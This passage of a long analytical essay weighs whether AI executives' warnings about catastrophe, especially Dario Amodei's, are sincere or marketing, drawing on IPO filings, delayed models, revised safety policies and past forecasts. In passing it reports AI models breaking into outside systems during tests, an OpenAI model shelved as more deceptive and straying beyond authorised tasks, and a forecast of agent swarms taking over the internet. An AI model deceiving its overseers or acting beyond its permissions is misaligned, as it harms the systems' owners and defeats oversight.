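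An older experiment suggests that disbelief may not last. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) found that people at first discounted material from sources they distrusted, but their scepticism faded over time as they tended to separate what they had read from who had written it. If the same happens with AI, someone who dismisses a chief executive's warning as marketing may later remember only that AI is dangerous. The warning would then add to public fear without improving the executive's reputation.

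### Investors' complaints

Gavin Baker, the investor who accused Amodei of wanting control of the industry, also blamed him for feeding the public's negative view of AI, Kahn reports. That view has contributed to opposition to data centres across the United States. Baker feared that the hostility was making business difficult for AI companies and would endanger American leadership, and he wanted Amodei to present a more positive picture. He would have had no reason to ask for that if he had thought the warnings were good advertising.

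The opposition is real. Fortune (2026) reports that several pollsters dated the turn in opinion to February and March of that year, when a majority opposed data centres for the first time. That timing doesn't match any particular warning. Amodei had made his forecast about office jobs the previous May, and the most widely read warning of 2026 came in September, when Jacob Coxon, a junior Anthropic employee, posted that AI could end humanity. Many smaller warnings could have had a gradual effect, but people were also worried about electricity bills.

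Amodei's account of the hostility has shifted. In his June essay, he called opposition to data centres largely "a symbol or outlet" for economic anxieties about AI. Platformer (2026) also identifies fear of job loss as a primary anxiety behind the opposition. Amodei is probably the best-known forecaster of such losses, so this explanation makes it more likely that his warnings contributed. In August, answering Baker, he denied that he or any other AI leader was the main cause. In the extract that Willison (2026) reproduces, he blamed a decades-old "crisis of trust" in which ordinary people expect companies and governments to cheat them. He wrote that actually curing cancer would help but a cheerful marketing campaign would not.

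Both explanations may be partly right, but Amodei's August answer makes it harder to defend the warnings as statements against interest. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, quotes his conclusion that honesty about risks is "no worse than" ignoring them for a company's credibility, and may be better. If so, an executive gives up little public trust by speaking honestly, and Amodei's defense against Baker weakens any claim that his warnings took courage.

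Other people in the industry evidently think the warnings are bad for business. After Coxon's post, Axios described the labs as in "full panic" about public opinion. Their worst fear was that both political parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. Coxon was not an executive, and his post was presumably not marketing, so the alarm shows only that the companies disliked losing control of the message.

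### A cost to the industry can be a gain to the speaker

Baker was complaining about harm to the whole industry. If frightened voters block a data centre, every company that needs computing power may pay more for it, including those that never warned anyone. But the benefit of a reputation for caution goes to the company that earned it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that warnings delay enough data centres to cost AI companies $10 billion, including $1.5 billion for Anthropic. Suppose also that Anthropic's reputation for caution brings it $2 billion in profit from customers who would otherwise have chosen a rival.

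| | Anthropic | Its rivals | Whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed data centres | −$1.5 billion | −$8.5 billion | −$10 billion |
| Customers who switch | +$2 billion | −$2 billion | 0 |
| Total | +$0.5 billion | −$10.5 billion | −$10 billion |

In this example the warnings hurt the industry, as Baker says, and help Anthropic, as CNN's writer says. If the switching customers were worth only $1 billion, Anthropic would lose $0.5 billion by speaking, and silence would be better for everyone's profits. Outsiders don't know the real figures. This may also be why Jensen Huang of Nvidia has been among Amodei's sharpest critics. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, so it loses from any slowdown in building and gains nothing when a customer moves from ChatGPT to Claude.

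Warnings may also affect each company's business differently. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses. OpenAI had 800 million weekly users in late 2025 and was increasingly making products for consumers. If talk of catastrophe reassures corporate buyers and repels the public, then the same warning hurts Altman's business more than Amodei's, and is better evidence of sincerity when Altman gives it. Hassabis and Suleyman work for companies that sell so much else that a warning about AI probably has little effect on total sales.

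### Trouble with officials

Political hostility is easier to see as a harm to the speaker, because officials can direct it at one company. David Sacks's attack in October 2025 was a direct response to Clark's essay about fear. A year later, Stan (2026) reported in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* that Senator Moreno had accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

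Anthropic told investors that its stance on safety could have further consequences, including "disproportionate regulatory action", Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. According to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), which quotes Axios, the company had no plans to change its behaviour.

Hostile words have not always kept Anthropic from winning government business. Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that Amodei was absent from a White House dinner for technology leaders in September 2025 and from the president's trip to Britain. But the Pentagon had given the company a two-year, $200 million contract that July. Amodei told Kahn that agreeing with everything officials wanted would surely help the business "in some way".

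The much more serious dispute of 2026 began when the military wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports the company's concern that the dispute would lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. Anthropic could have refused the military's terms without ever mentioning extinction, so most of any lost sales should not be counted as a cost of its warnings.

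Officials and Anthropic swapped roles in June 2026, when the White House worried that users could get around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and imposed export controls on it. Semafor reported that Anthropic had brushed off those concerns, though the company would have had good reason to think its safeguards were adequate if its tests had shown that. A warning about what AI might do in a few years leaves today's customers free to keep buying, but a warning like the government's, that the current product is unsafe, would stop them.

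### What corporate customers are buying

The best evidence that Anthropic's reputation brings in business comes from its customers. Nick Johnston, who manages technology partnerships at Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's own clients, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Salesforce did more business with Anthropic even though its chief executive, Marc Benioff, had clashed with Amodei over his warnings about jobs.

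Amodei spoke to Kahn of "synergies" between safety research and building models that businesses like. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, said at a WIRED event in December 2025 that the market would reward safe AI. She compared publishing a model's failures to a carmaker publishing crash tests. A film of a dummy flying through a windscreen is alarming, but buyers may prefer that car if they learn that the manufacturer then fixed the fault.

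The crash-test comparison explains well how a disclosure can sell a product, but it applies less widely than it seems to. A manufacturer can fix a fault found in a crash test before selling the car, while Amodei says nobody has solved the problem behind his extinction warnings. Corporate customers mostly care about fixable faults. They want a model that rarely invents facts, keeps company secrets and follows instructions. Kate Jensen, then head of Anthropic's American operation, told Kahn that many clients preferred Claude because they trusted it to work.

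They also wanted a model that did the job well. Kahn concluded that Claude was winning corporate customers largely because it outperformed its rivals at tasks such as coding. Customers could choose it for that reason without believing that AI might end the world. The design company Figma chose it for a tool that turns written instructions into working apps, while still using OpenAI's and Google's models elsewhere. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched some office features to Claude because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better.

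Anthropic's reputation may be more valuable in hiring. Semafor reported that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House had strengthened its standing with the engineers it was trying to recruit. According to the website The State of AI, Coxon had joined the company because of that reputation. He then became an example of the risk in hiring people who take the danger of AI seriously, because an employer can't control what they say about it.

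Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that the warnings work on engineers, corporate buyers and investors, who see them as diligence, but alarm the general public. She writes that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against advertisements showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because these might remind people of crashes. Pan Am kept advertising its security in the 1980s, until a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988. The other airlines then permanently stopped using the word "safe".

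Anthropic has done the opposite of what the airlines learned to do. Gioino describes its television advertisement "There's hope in hard questions", which opened with a burning house, then showed facial recognition, a person sleeping on the street and rows of tombstones. A voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman said he had thought the advertisement was satire.

The advertisement is some evidence against the claim that silence would be better for business. Companies do not usually pay to broadcast messages they expect to harm them. Marketing departments do make mistakes, and the advertisement asked questions about AI without predicting extinction. But Anthropic's marketers evidently believed that the company would benefit from showing images of danger and then presenting itself as willing to face that danger.

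### Did the warnings raise the valuation?

Anthropic's value rose enormously while Amodei was issuing warnings, and people who make the hype charge often mention the rise and the warnings together. The company's sales rose even faster. The valuations below come from Kahn's two articles, and the May 2026 revenue figure comes from the second. The August 2025 revenue figure comes from Anthropic's funding announcement of September 2, 2025, in which the company reported that revenue had reached an annual rate of over $5 billion by August.

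| | August 2025 | May 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $183 billion | $965 billion | 5.3 times |
| Revenue, annual rate | Just over $5 billion | $47 billion | About 9 times |
| Valuation per dollar of revenue | About $36 | About $21 | Fell |

The last row fell by more than 40 percent, whereas one might expect it to rise if warnings had persuaded investors to pay for power that the company had not yet turned into sales. Anthropic had told investors in August 2025 that it could bring in as much as $26 billion in 2026, and by May it was selling at nearly twice that rate. Beating its forecasts by that much would make a company more valuable even if its chief executive said nothing in public.

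This arithmetic doesn't prove that the warnings had no effect. Investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company grows, and that price might have fallen further without the warnings. The warnings could also have increased revenue by attracting customers or recruits.

Research on ordinary companies gives the hype charge little support. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), John Campbell and colleagues studied the lists of risks that American public companies have had to include in their annual reports since 2005. Companies that faced more risk disclosed more of it, and investors treated the disclosures as signs of risk when they priced the shares. But the finding may not apply to warnings about superhuman AI, which, unlike warnings about a lawsuit or a lost supplier, imply that the company has built something extraordinary.

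A better test would compare Anthropic's share price with the rest of the market in the hours after Amodei publishes a warning. This was impossible before November 19, 2026, when Anthropic first had a daily share price, because its valuation changed only when it raised money. Researchers would still have to exclude warnings published close to a model release, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have made that hard. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reports that in one fortnight around the start of June both companies called for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed to go public.

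### As the share sales approached

If executives really found that warnings hurt business, the time to stop giving them would be the months before an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

Amodei and Altman did soften one kind of warning, about job losses, as their companies headed for IPOs. Ma writes that Amodei, who had predicted that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs, was by August 2026 describing AI as a multiplier of output rather than a destroyer of jobs. In his June essay, published around the time of the filing, Amodei still saw "a decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss, but stressed that Anthropic tried to help customers do more with the workers they had.

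A critic will conclude that the executives adjusted their forecasts to please investors. The executives could reply that the evidence had changed, or at least had not yet matched the earlier forecast. Platformer, which takes fears about jobs seriously, also found that the data were mixed and that there was no AI jobs crisis yet. Securities law may also have influenced what the executives said. American companies must be careful about publicity while they prepare to sell shares, and Anthropic announced its confidential filing in a few dry sentences, without giving a price or the number of shares.

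Amodei warned about catastrophe even as Anthropic prepared for its IPO, calling for a slowdown in September. That month, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reported that the company was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, while Altman thought it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public. If Amodei cared mainly about money and thought such warnings were ruinous for business, one would expect him to have stayed silent before the share sale.

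But a cynical adviser might have recommended this combination. Talk of lost jobs antagonizes voters and customers' employees, whereas talk of superhuman AI makes the product sound important. If the executives did soften the job warnings for commercial reasons, then those warnings were against their interest, and Amodei deserves more credit for making them in May 2025 than CNN's writer gave him. By the same reasoning, he deserves less credit for the warnings he kept.

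Product announcements also changed. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasted two releases in early September. OpenAI cautioned that the safeguards on its Astra model might interrupt legitimate work, while Anthropic, which was closer to its IPO, promised 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. That promise does show that Anthropic knew when customers would rather hear about convenience. It need not mean the company had become careless, because fewer mistaken refusals are an improvement if the safeguards still catch dangerous requests.

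Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, became public on October 26. In it, the company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. In the risk factors, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It also admitted that its models' abilities might improve faster than its safety measures, and that its success depended on building the best models.

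The State of AI argues that this warning is different because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors, whereas Anthropic had risked little by discussing existential risk, which had also helped distinguish its brand. That is true, and the liability makes the specific admissions about Anthropic's own models more credible. But it doesn't make the warning about humanity stronger evidence of sincerity, because investors who lose money can sue over a risk the company failed to mention, but can rarely sue over one it described too gloomily. Even a cynical company would therefore have included extinction in its prospectus if its chief executive had discussed it publicly for years.

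Anthropic's warnings about AI's risks did not stop investors from buying its shares, though this does not show that the warnings helped the sale. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion, and another $26 billion in a private sale. Amodei spoke about the risks again before he rang the opening bell at the Nasdaq, saying there was a "gigantic difference" between paying little attention to safety and being obsessed with it.

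Public shareholders would have trouble ordering him to stop. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board. But shareholders who think the warnings are bad for business can sell, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay its staff in stock.

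## What have they given up that shows they mean it?

In March 2025, an interviewer told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing, and asked him for specific examples. Amodei answered with things the company had done to its own disadvantage, and he and other executives have since added to the list. A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would have been less willing to make it. The strength of that evidence therefore depends on how much the company lost, who else can confirm the loss, and whether a firm with no fear of catastrophe might have done the same to protect its reputation or improve its product.

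### The examples from 2025

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company wasn't sure how safe the model was, he said, or whether it wanted to be the one to start a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". They may have been enormous, given ChatGPT's popularity, but nobody can say how many of its users Claude would have won. We also have only Anthropic's word that the model was ready six months early.

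A company could also delay a chatbot for commercial reasons. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Google executives had told staff the company must move more conservatively than a small start-up, because a chatbot's false answers could damage its reputation. Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent to the Claude delay is Sparrow, a chatbot it described that same year but never released to the public. Concern for reputation explains Anthropic's delay less well, because Anthropic had no product at all, while Google had a search business to protect.

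Amodei's second example was interpretability research, which tries to work out from a model's internals why it behaves as it does. He said a team had worked on this for about four years, that the work had no commercial value, and that Anthropic published the results so that others could use them. The papers are public, but he didn't say how much they cost. Anthropic may also have had other reasons to fund the work, since companies sometimes pay for such research to attract good scientists, and one of its founders, Chris Olah, had started the field.

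Amodei also cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. He said Anthropic was the first to publish such a policy and that the other companies followed within months. Anthropic gave up little by publishing the policy, because it was mostly a promise to make sacrifices later.

### Models held back

In October 2026 Amodei published a longer list in reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised Anthropic's leaked bill. It contained nine decisions from the past year that Amodei said had hurt the company commercially and made AI safer (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). One was the delay of Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. A month later he disclosed another delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Kahn reports that OpenAI also paused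 training after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

| What the company delayed | For how long | Reason it gave | Possible business reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Mythos | About four months, from February to June 2026 | Safeguards against cyberattacks were not ready | Avoiding blame for customers' attacks |
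| Some of OpenAI's training | Two weeks, and longer for some of the largest runs | The Hugging Face attack, and "critical" cyber risk from another model | Avoiding a second attack and the lawsuits it could bring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI dropped the October release and put out GPT-6.2 Astra in November | It fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests | An agent that exceeds its instructions is a poor product |
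| Training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment | A stolen model could help competitors |

Amodei wrote that by holding Mythos back, Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use it. The sacrifice is hard to see in the company's sales. Kahn cites figures showing that annualized revenue grew about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, while Anthropic's best model was mostly off the market. Sales might have grown faster with Mythos on general release, but the delay didn't endanger the business.

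The delay did give defenders some time. Constantin notes that in October Anthropic said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos.

OpenAI's two-week pause is weaker evidence, because it came after an accident. Almost any company would stop and investigate if its software had just broken into another firm's systems. The longer hold on its largest training runs is stronger evidence, because OpenAI was also responding to harm that hadn't happened yet. Kahn reports that OpenAI introduced its new controls partly because the unreleased Astra model, which had no part in the attack, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework.

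OpenAI probably lost some sales to competitors by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, though it has given no figure. According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Corporate customers would dislike both faults, so a developer could shelve such a model for commercial reasons, even if it weren't worried about catastrophe.

Anthropic's six-week delay is the better signal of the two, if Amodei's account is right. He said no security incident or credible threat of one had prompted it. Anthropic kept selling its existing models during the delay, so it lost little of the $7.5 billion that six weeks of revenue comes to at an annual rate of $65 billion. It gave up part of its position in a race so close that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial." If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay used up nearly half of it.

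Only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started training. But it now has public shareholders, who could sue over a false statement about something so important to the business.

### Customers turned away

Anthropic has also restricted sales to companies under Chinese control. Amodei said in October 2025 that it was the only frontier company to do so, and that it was "forgoing significant short-term revenue" as a result. He gave no amount, but the Financial Times had reported the previous month that an Anthropic executive put the effect on revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of $250 million would have been about 5 percent of the company's annual revenue at the time.

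Anthropic had business reasons to refuse these customers. Some of them might have used Claude to improve competing models, and the policy was likely to please Washington. Amodei mentioned the policy in a statement defending Anthropic against the charge that it was working against the administration. The refusal fits his long-standing fear of authoritarian governments with powerful AI, but it is weak evidence that he fears AI will escape human control.

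The dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain as a business decision. Nolan reports that Anthropic would not allow the military to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

A year of the military contract was worth about 1.4 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue in October 2025, so the company could have absorbed the loss. A federal ban and an official designation that might frighten other customers were a much larger risk. Unlike the other sacrifices, this one has good outside confirmation. A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its First Amendment rights. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September,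 and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic's leaders may not have foreseen how hard the government would hit back, so their initial refusal may have done the company more harm than they had meant to accept. But eight months later they were still in court and hadn't given in. The fight also won the company admirers among the engineers it wanted to hire, though it would be a risky way to recruit. It is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will risk a lot of money for a principle. But that principle concerns what governments may do with AI, and a person could hold it while thinking talk of extinction absurd.

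Google, by contrast, dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It did so in February 2025, and Google DeepMind's Hassabis co-wrote the post, which explained the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI.

Some of the smaller items on Amodei's October list also turned customers away. He said that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons were so strict that biologists joked about them, and that competitors sometimes used them as a selling point against Claude. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions another of his items, which may be the most expensive of all, a contribution of 5 percent in stock to a fund for the public benefit. If that means 5 percent of the whole company, it was worth about $48 billion at the May valuation. A gift that large shows generosity and answers critics who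 think the founders only want to be rich, but a company that expected AI to be entirely safe could have made it too.

### Access for evaluators, and Altman's shares

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, without waiting for competitors to do the same. Nolan (2026) called the access permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Amodei wanted the evaluators to check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. The company gives up some secrecy and risks an embarrassing report. By November, Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators.

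This sacrifice could make the others easier to verify, because evaluators inside the company could see when a model was ready and why the company held it back. Anthropic could also gain commercially, since business customers may value a supplier that outsiders inspect. Altman responded within hours that OpenAI would "do the same" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). OpenAI would give up nothing until it carried out that promise, and copying a popular policy is weaker evidence of a company's sincerity than being first.

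Altman's best-known sacrifice is forgoing equity in OpenAI. When a senator asked in May 2023 whether he made a lot of money, he answered that OpenAI paid him enough for health insurance and that he had no equity in the company. He later acknowledged a very small indirect interest through an old Y Combinator fund. In September 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to give him shares when it restructured, and Bloomberg reported that a 7 percent stake was under discussion. Altman denied that there was a plan to give him a giant stake. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025 without giving him any shares.

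*‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a $500 billion valuation for OpenAI, at which a 7 percent stake would have been worth $35 billion. Altman's lack of shares is a real answer to anyone who thinks he talks about extinction to raise the value of his own holdings. It is a weaker answer to the hype charge against OpenAI, which needs a high valuation to raise money whether or not its chief executive owns shares. Altman was already rich from other investments, and running one of the most important companies in the world has rewards besides money. His lack of shares also doesn't show that he is afraid of AI.

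### Promises that loosened

When he listed his examples in 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic's commitments had "held up pretty well" and that he was keeping his fingers crossed. The most important one did not hold up. The original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces, Calvin says that the third version abandons the commitments to slow or stop unilaterally when the company can't give enough assurance about the risks. Calvin also objected to a second, weaker framework that has no binding rules about how Anthropic uses its models internally.

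Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. An early policy probably did contain rules that made little sense once researchers knew more, and a company shouldn't have to follow a bad rule forever. But the promise to stop even if competitors didn't required the biggest sacrifice of anything in the policy, so it was the best evidence outsiders had of how serious Anthropic was. Anthropic can still slow down, as its six-week delay shows, but it now decides each time whether a delay is worthwhile, and outsiders find out afterwards.

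OpenAI had loosened its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, allowing itself to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only after confirming that the risks had changed, would announce the decision, and would keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. Even with these conditions, a less careful competitor could now lead OpenAI to relax its requirements. The framework still had some force in 2026, when OpenAI used it to rate Astra's cyber risk as critical.

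Both companies have also continued to build as fast as their money allows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. The committed spending equals about 12 years of revenue at the August rate. Commitments like these are the opposite of a costly signal, because they make a long pause more expensive for the company that makes them. Calvin's list included $500 billion of such deals, and Amodei replied that they were ordinary business and came before his call to slow down.

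The prospectus is more awkward for Amodei. In September, he wrote that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "very carefully, if at all". Six weeks later, on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that "closing the loop" on this process was its core plan and that it would lose to its competitors without it. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down how much the company would give up for safety. Lawyers draft these documents to protect a company from lawsuits, which may explain some of the difference in tone but would not explain a different business plan.

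Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic was trying to keep revenue growing tenfold a year, and that the pressure to survive economically while keeping its values was "just incredible", Fortune reports. That month Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic. In a letter that Rogelberg quotes, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people there to let their values govern their actions. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would do them too much harm.

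Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, agrees that the decisions on Amodei's October list involved substantial sacrifices. He adds that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the company's decision, in ways the public can't always see. That seems about right, and it makes the nine sacrifices weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be.

### Why they are still building it

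Critics think the warnings demand a much larger sacrifice than any of these, which is to stop building AI. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Most people who believed that about their own product would stop making it. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to quit.

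The executives say they build AI because others would build it anyway, and less carefully. Amodei wrote in September that if companies like his did not build AI, humanity would lose its benefits or the technology would end up with authoritarian powers. In November he added that a careful company at the frontier can lead others to adopt better practices, so that the total risk is lower than if Anthropic didn't exist. He called a halt "infeasible and undesirable", but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

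The economics blogger Nicholas Decker makes a commercial version of the argument. His *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) argues that careful companies need a lead and some market power to afford safety measures. In his view, if they paused, the companies behind would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks to stay ahead. An AI company sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

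The argument depends on how much an extra competitor speeds up the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if a careful company leads and 20 percent if a careless one does. Without the careful company, the risk is 20 percent. If it joins and has an even chance of leading, the risk falls to 15 percent. But if its arrival also makes everyone hurry, adding 6 percentage points to the risk whoever leads, the risk is 21 percent, and the careful company has made things slightly worse. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, but nobody has measured by how much.

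Every company can also give this answer, as OpenAI's founders did about Google and Anthropic's did about OpenAI. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compares an openly nationalistic plan with the writer Scott Alexander's fallback plan, in which the careful companies build dangerous AI as early as they can and spend their lead making it safe. Buterin finds Alexander's plan much more thoughtful in tone, but thinks that in practice both plans amount to "we are the good guys", so we must go faster. Alexander replies, as quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), that he would much prefer a pause by everyone, including governments, and that his second choice would be a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

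A company also needs a lead over its competitors before it can use that lead for safety work. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique on the forum LessWrong, predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month to spare when it matters. If that is right, a company might race for years to gain time for safety work and get only a few weeks.

Amodei made a small concession in his November essay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research on making future models more capable. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before humans lose control, so six 14-day waits would delay the disaster by 84 days. Amodei wants much longer waits, but only if his competitors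 must observe them too. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do.

That is too quick as a reply to Amodei, who would say that a delay by Anthropic alone might hand the lead to someone worse. Nate Soares, a longtime advocate of stopping, allows for this possibility. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he isn't sure what the right thing to do is in that position, but he is sure that people who take on building superintelligence also take on a greater duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances that supposedly leave them no choice. By that standard, supporting regulation and asking for a coordinated slowdown count in Amodei's favour, and the leaked bill counts against him.

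It seems clear that someone could sincerely believe the warnings and keep building AI, which is the important point for the hype charge. The reasoning for doing so may be wrong or self-serving, but people do act on it. Coxon, whose resignation thread alarmed the industry in September, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this is "not a marketing stunt". He said that many executives and senior researchers tone down in public what they fear in private. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and was accusing both of gambling with people's lives, so he had no obvious reason to flatter them.

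The reply that others would build it anyway also assumes that a company must either race or leave the field. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving describes an option in between. A frontier company would announce that it had stopped training more capable models, move the staff to safety research and existing products, and resume if its competitors did not follow. It would lose some of its lead without surrendering the field. Irving admits that it would be hard to judge whether others were responding, and that companies tend not to act on such ambiguous evidence. Still, a company that tried this would give up some of its lead before knowing whether anyone would join it, which an executive who cared only about winning would be very reluctant to do.

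## Have events borne the warnings out?

An executive can also tell his critics to wait and see. In November 2025, Amodei answered the charge that Anthropic's approach was "safety theater" by saying that "some of the things just can be verified now", CBS News reported. He said the rest would depend on the future, and that Anthropic would not always be right. He made a stronger claim in his June 2026 policy essay, writing that the evidence of AI's power and risks had "become undeniable" in the last few months.

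The reply that events have borne the warnings out is about the danger, whereas the other replies are about the speaker, so it could hold even if the executive were insincere. A warning that comes true doesn't prove that the executive was sincere, because a salesman can exaggerate for years before the product matches his claims.

The reply is only useful for warnings that could have turned out wrong. Executives often say that something "could" happen without giving a date, and no event can refute such a warning.

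### Six statements and what followed

Outsiders can check each statement below at least roughly, but they are not a fair sample of everything executives have predicted. The wording of the jobs forecast comes from a reporter's summary of Amodei's view.

| Who and when | Statement | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019 | It withheld GPT-2 over "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" | None | Not borne out for GPT-2, but people have misused later models |
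| Amodei, March 2025 | AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Roughly right at Anthropic, unproven elsewhere |
| Amodei, March 2025 | On models that give novices a virologist's skills: "We may actually hit that this year" | December 2025 | Unclear |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" within five years | May 2030 | Too early, and nowhere near half so far |
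| Anthropic, May 2026 | Models with similar hacking skills to Claude Mythos "will soon be more broadly available" | "Soon" | Right within months |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" in 6 to 12 months | September 2027 | Too early |

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a piece of text fairly convincingly. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it first published a much smaller version. It then released larger versions in stages. When it released the full model in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer science graduates had built their own copy. The episode gave critics of AI companies a good example of a supposedly dangerous product that turned out to be harmless.

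The worry looks more accurate about the technology than about that model. In 2025, according to CBS News, Anthropic disclosed that criminals, North Korea and hackers it believed were backed by China had misused Claude. OpenAI had also called its staged release an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

Amodei made the forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, adding that AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve months. He didn't say whose code. If he meant the code of all the world's programmers, the forecast was probably wrong. CBS News reported in November 2025 that Claude was helping to write 90 percent of Anthropic's code, which is close to what he predicted, but the figure is the company's own and "helping to write" is weaker than "writing". In June 2026 he claimed only that AI wrote "most of the code at major AI companies".

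Studies published in 2026 offer mixed evidence on the jobs forecast. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but saw no clear fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Amodei seems to have been right to worry about young workers in particular. But the forecast has more than three years to run, and these results fall far short of the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs.

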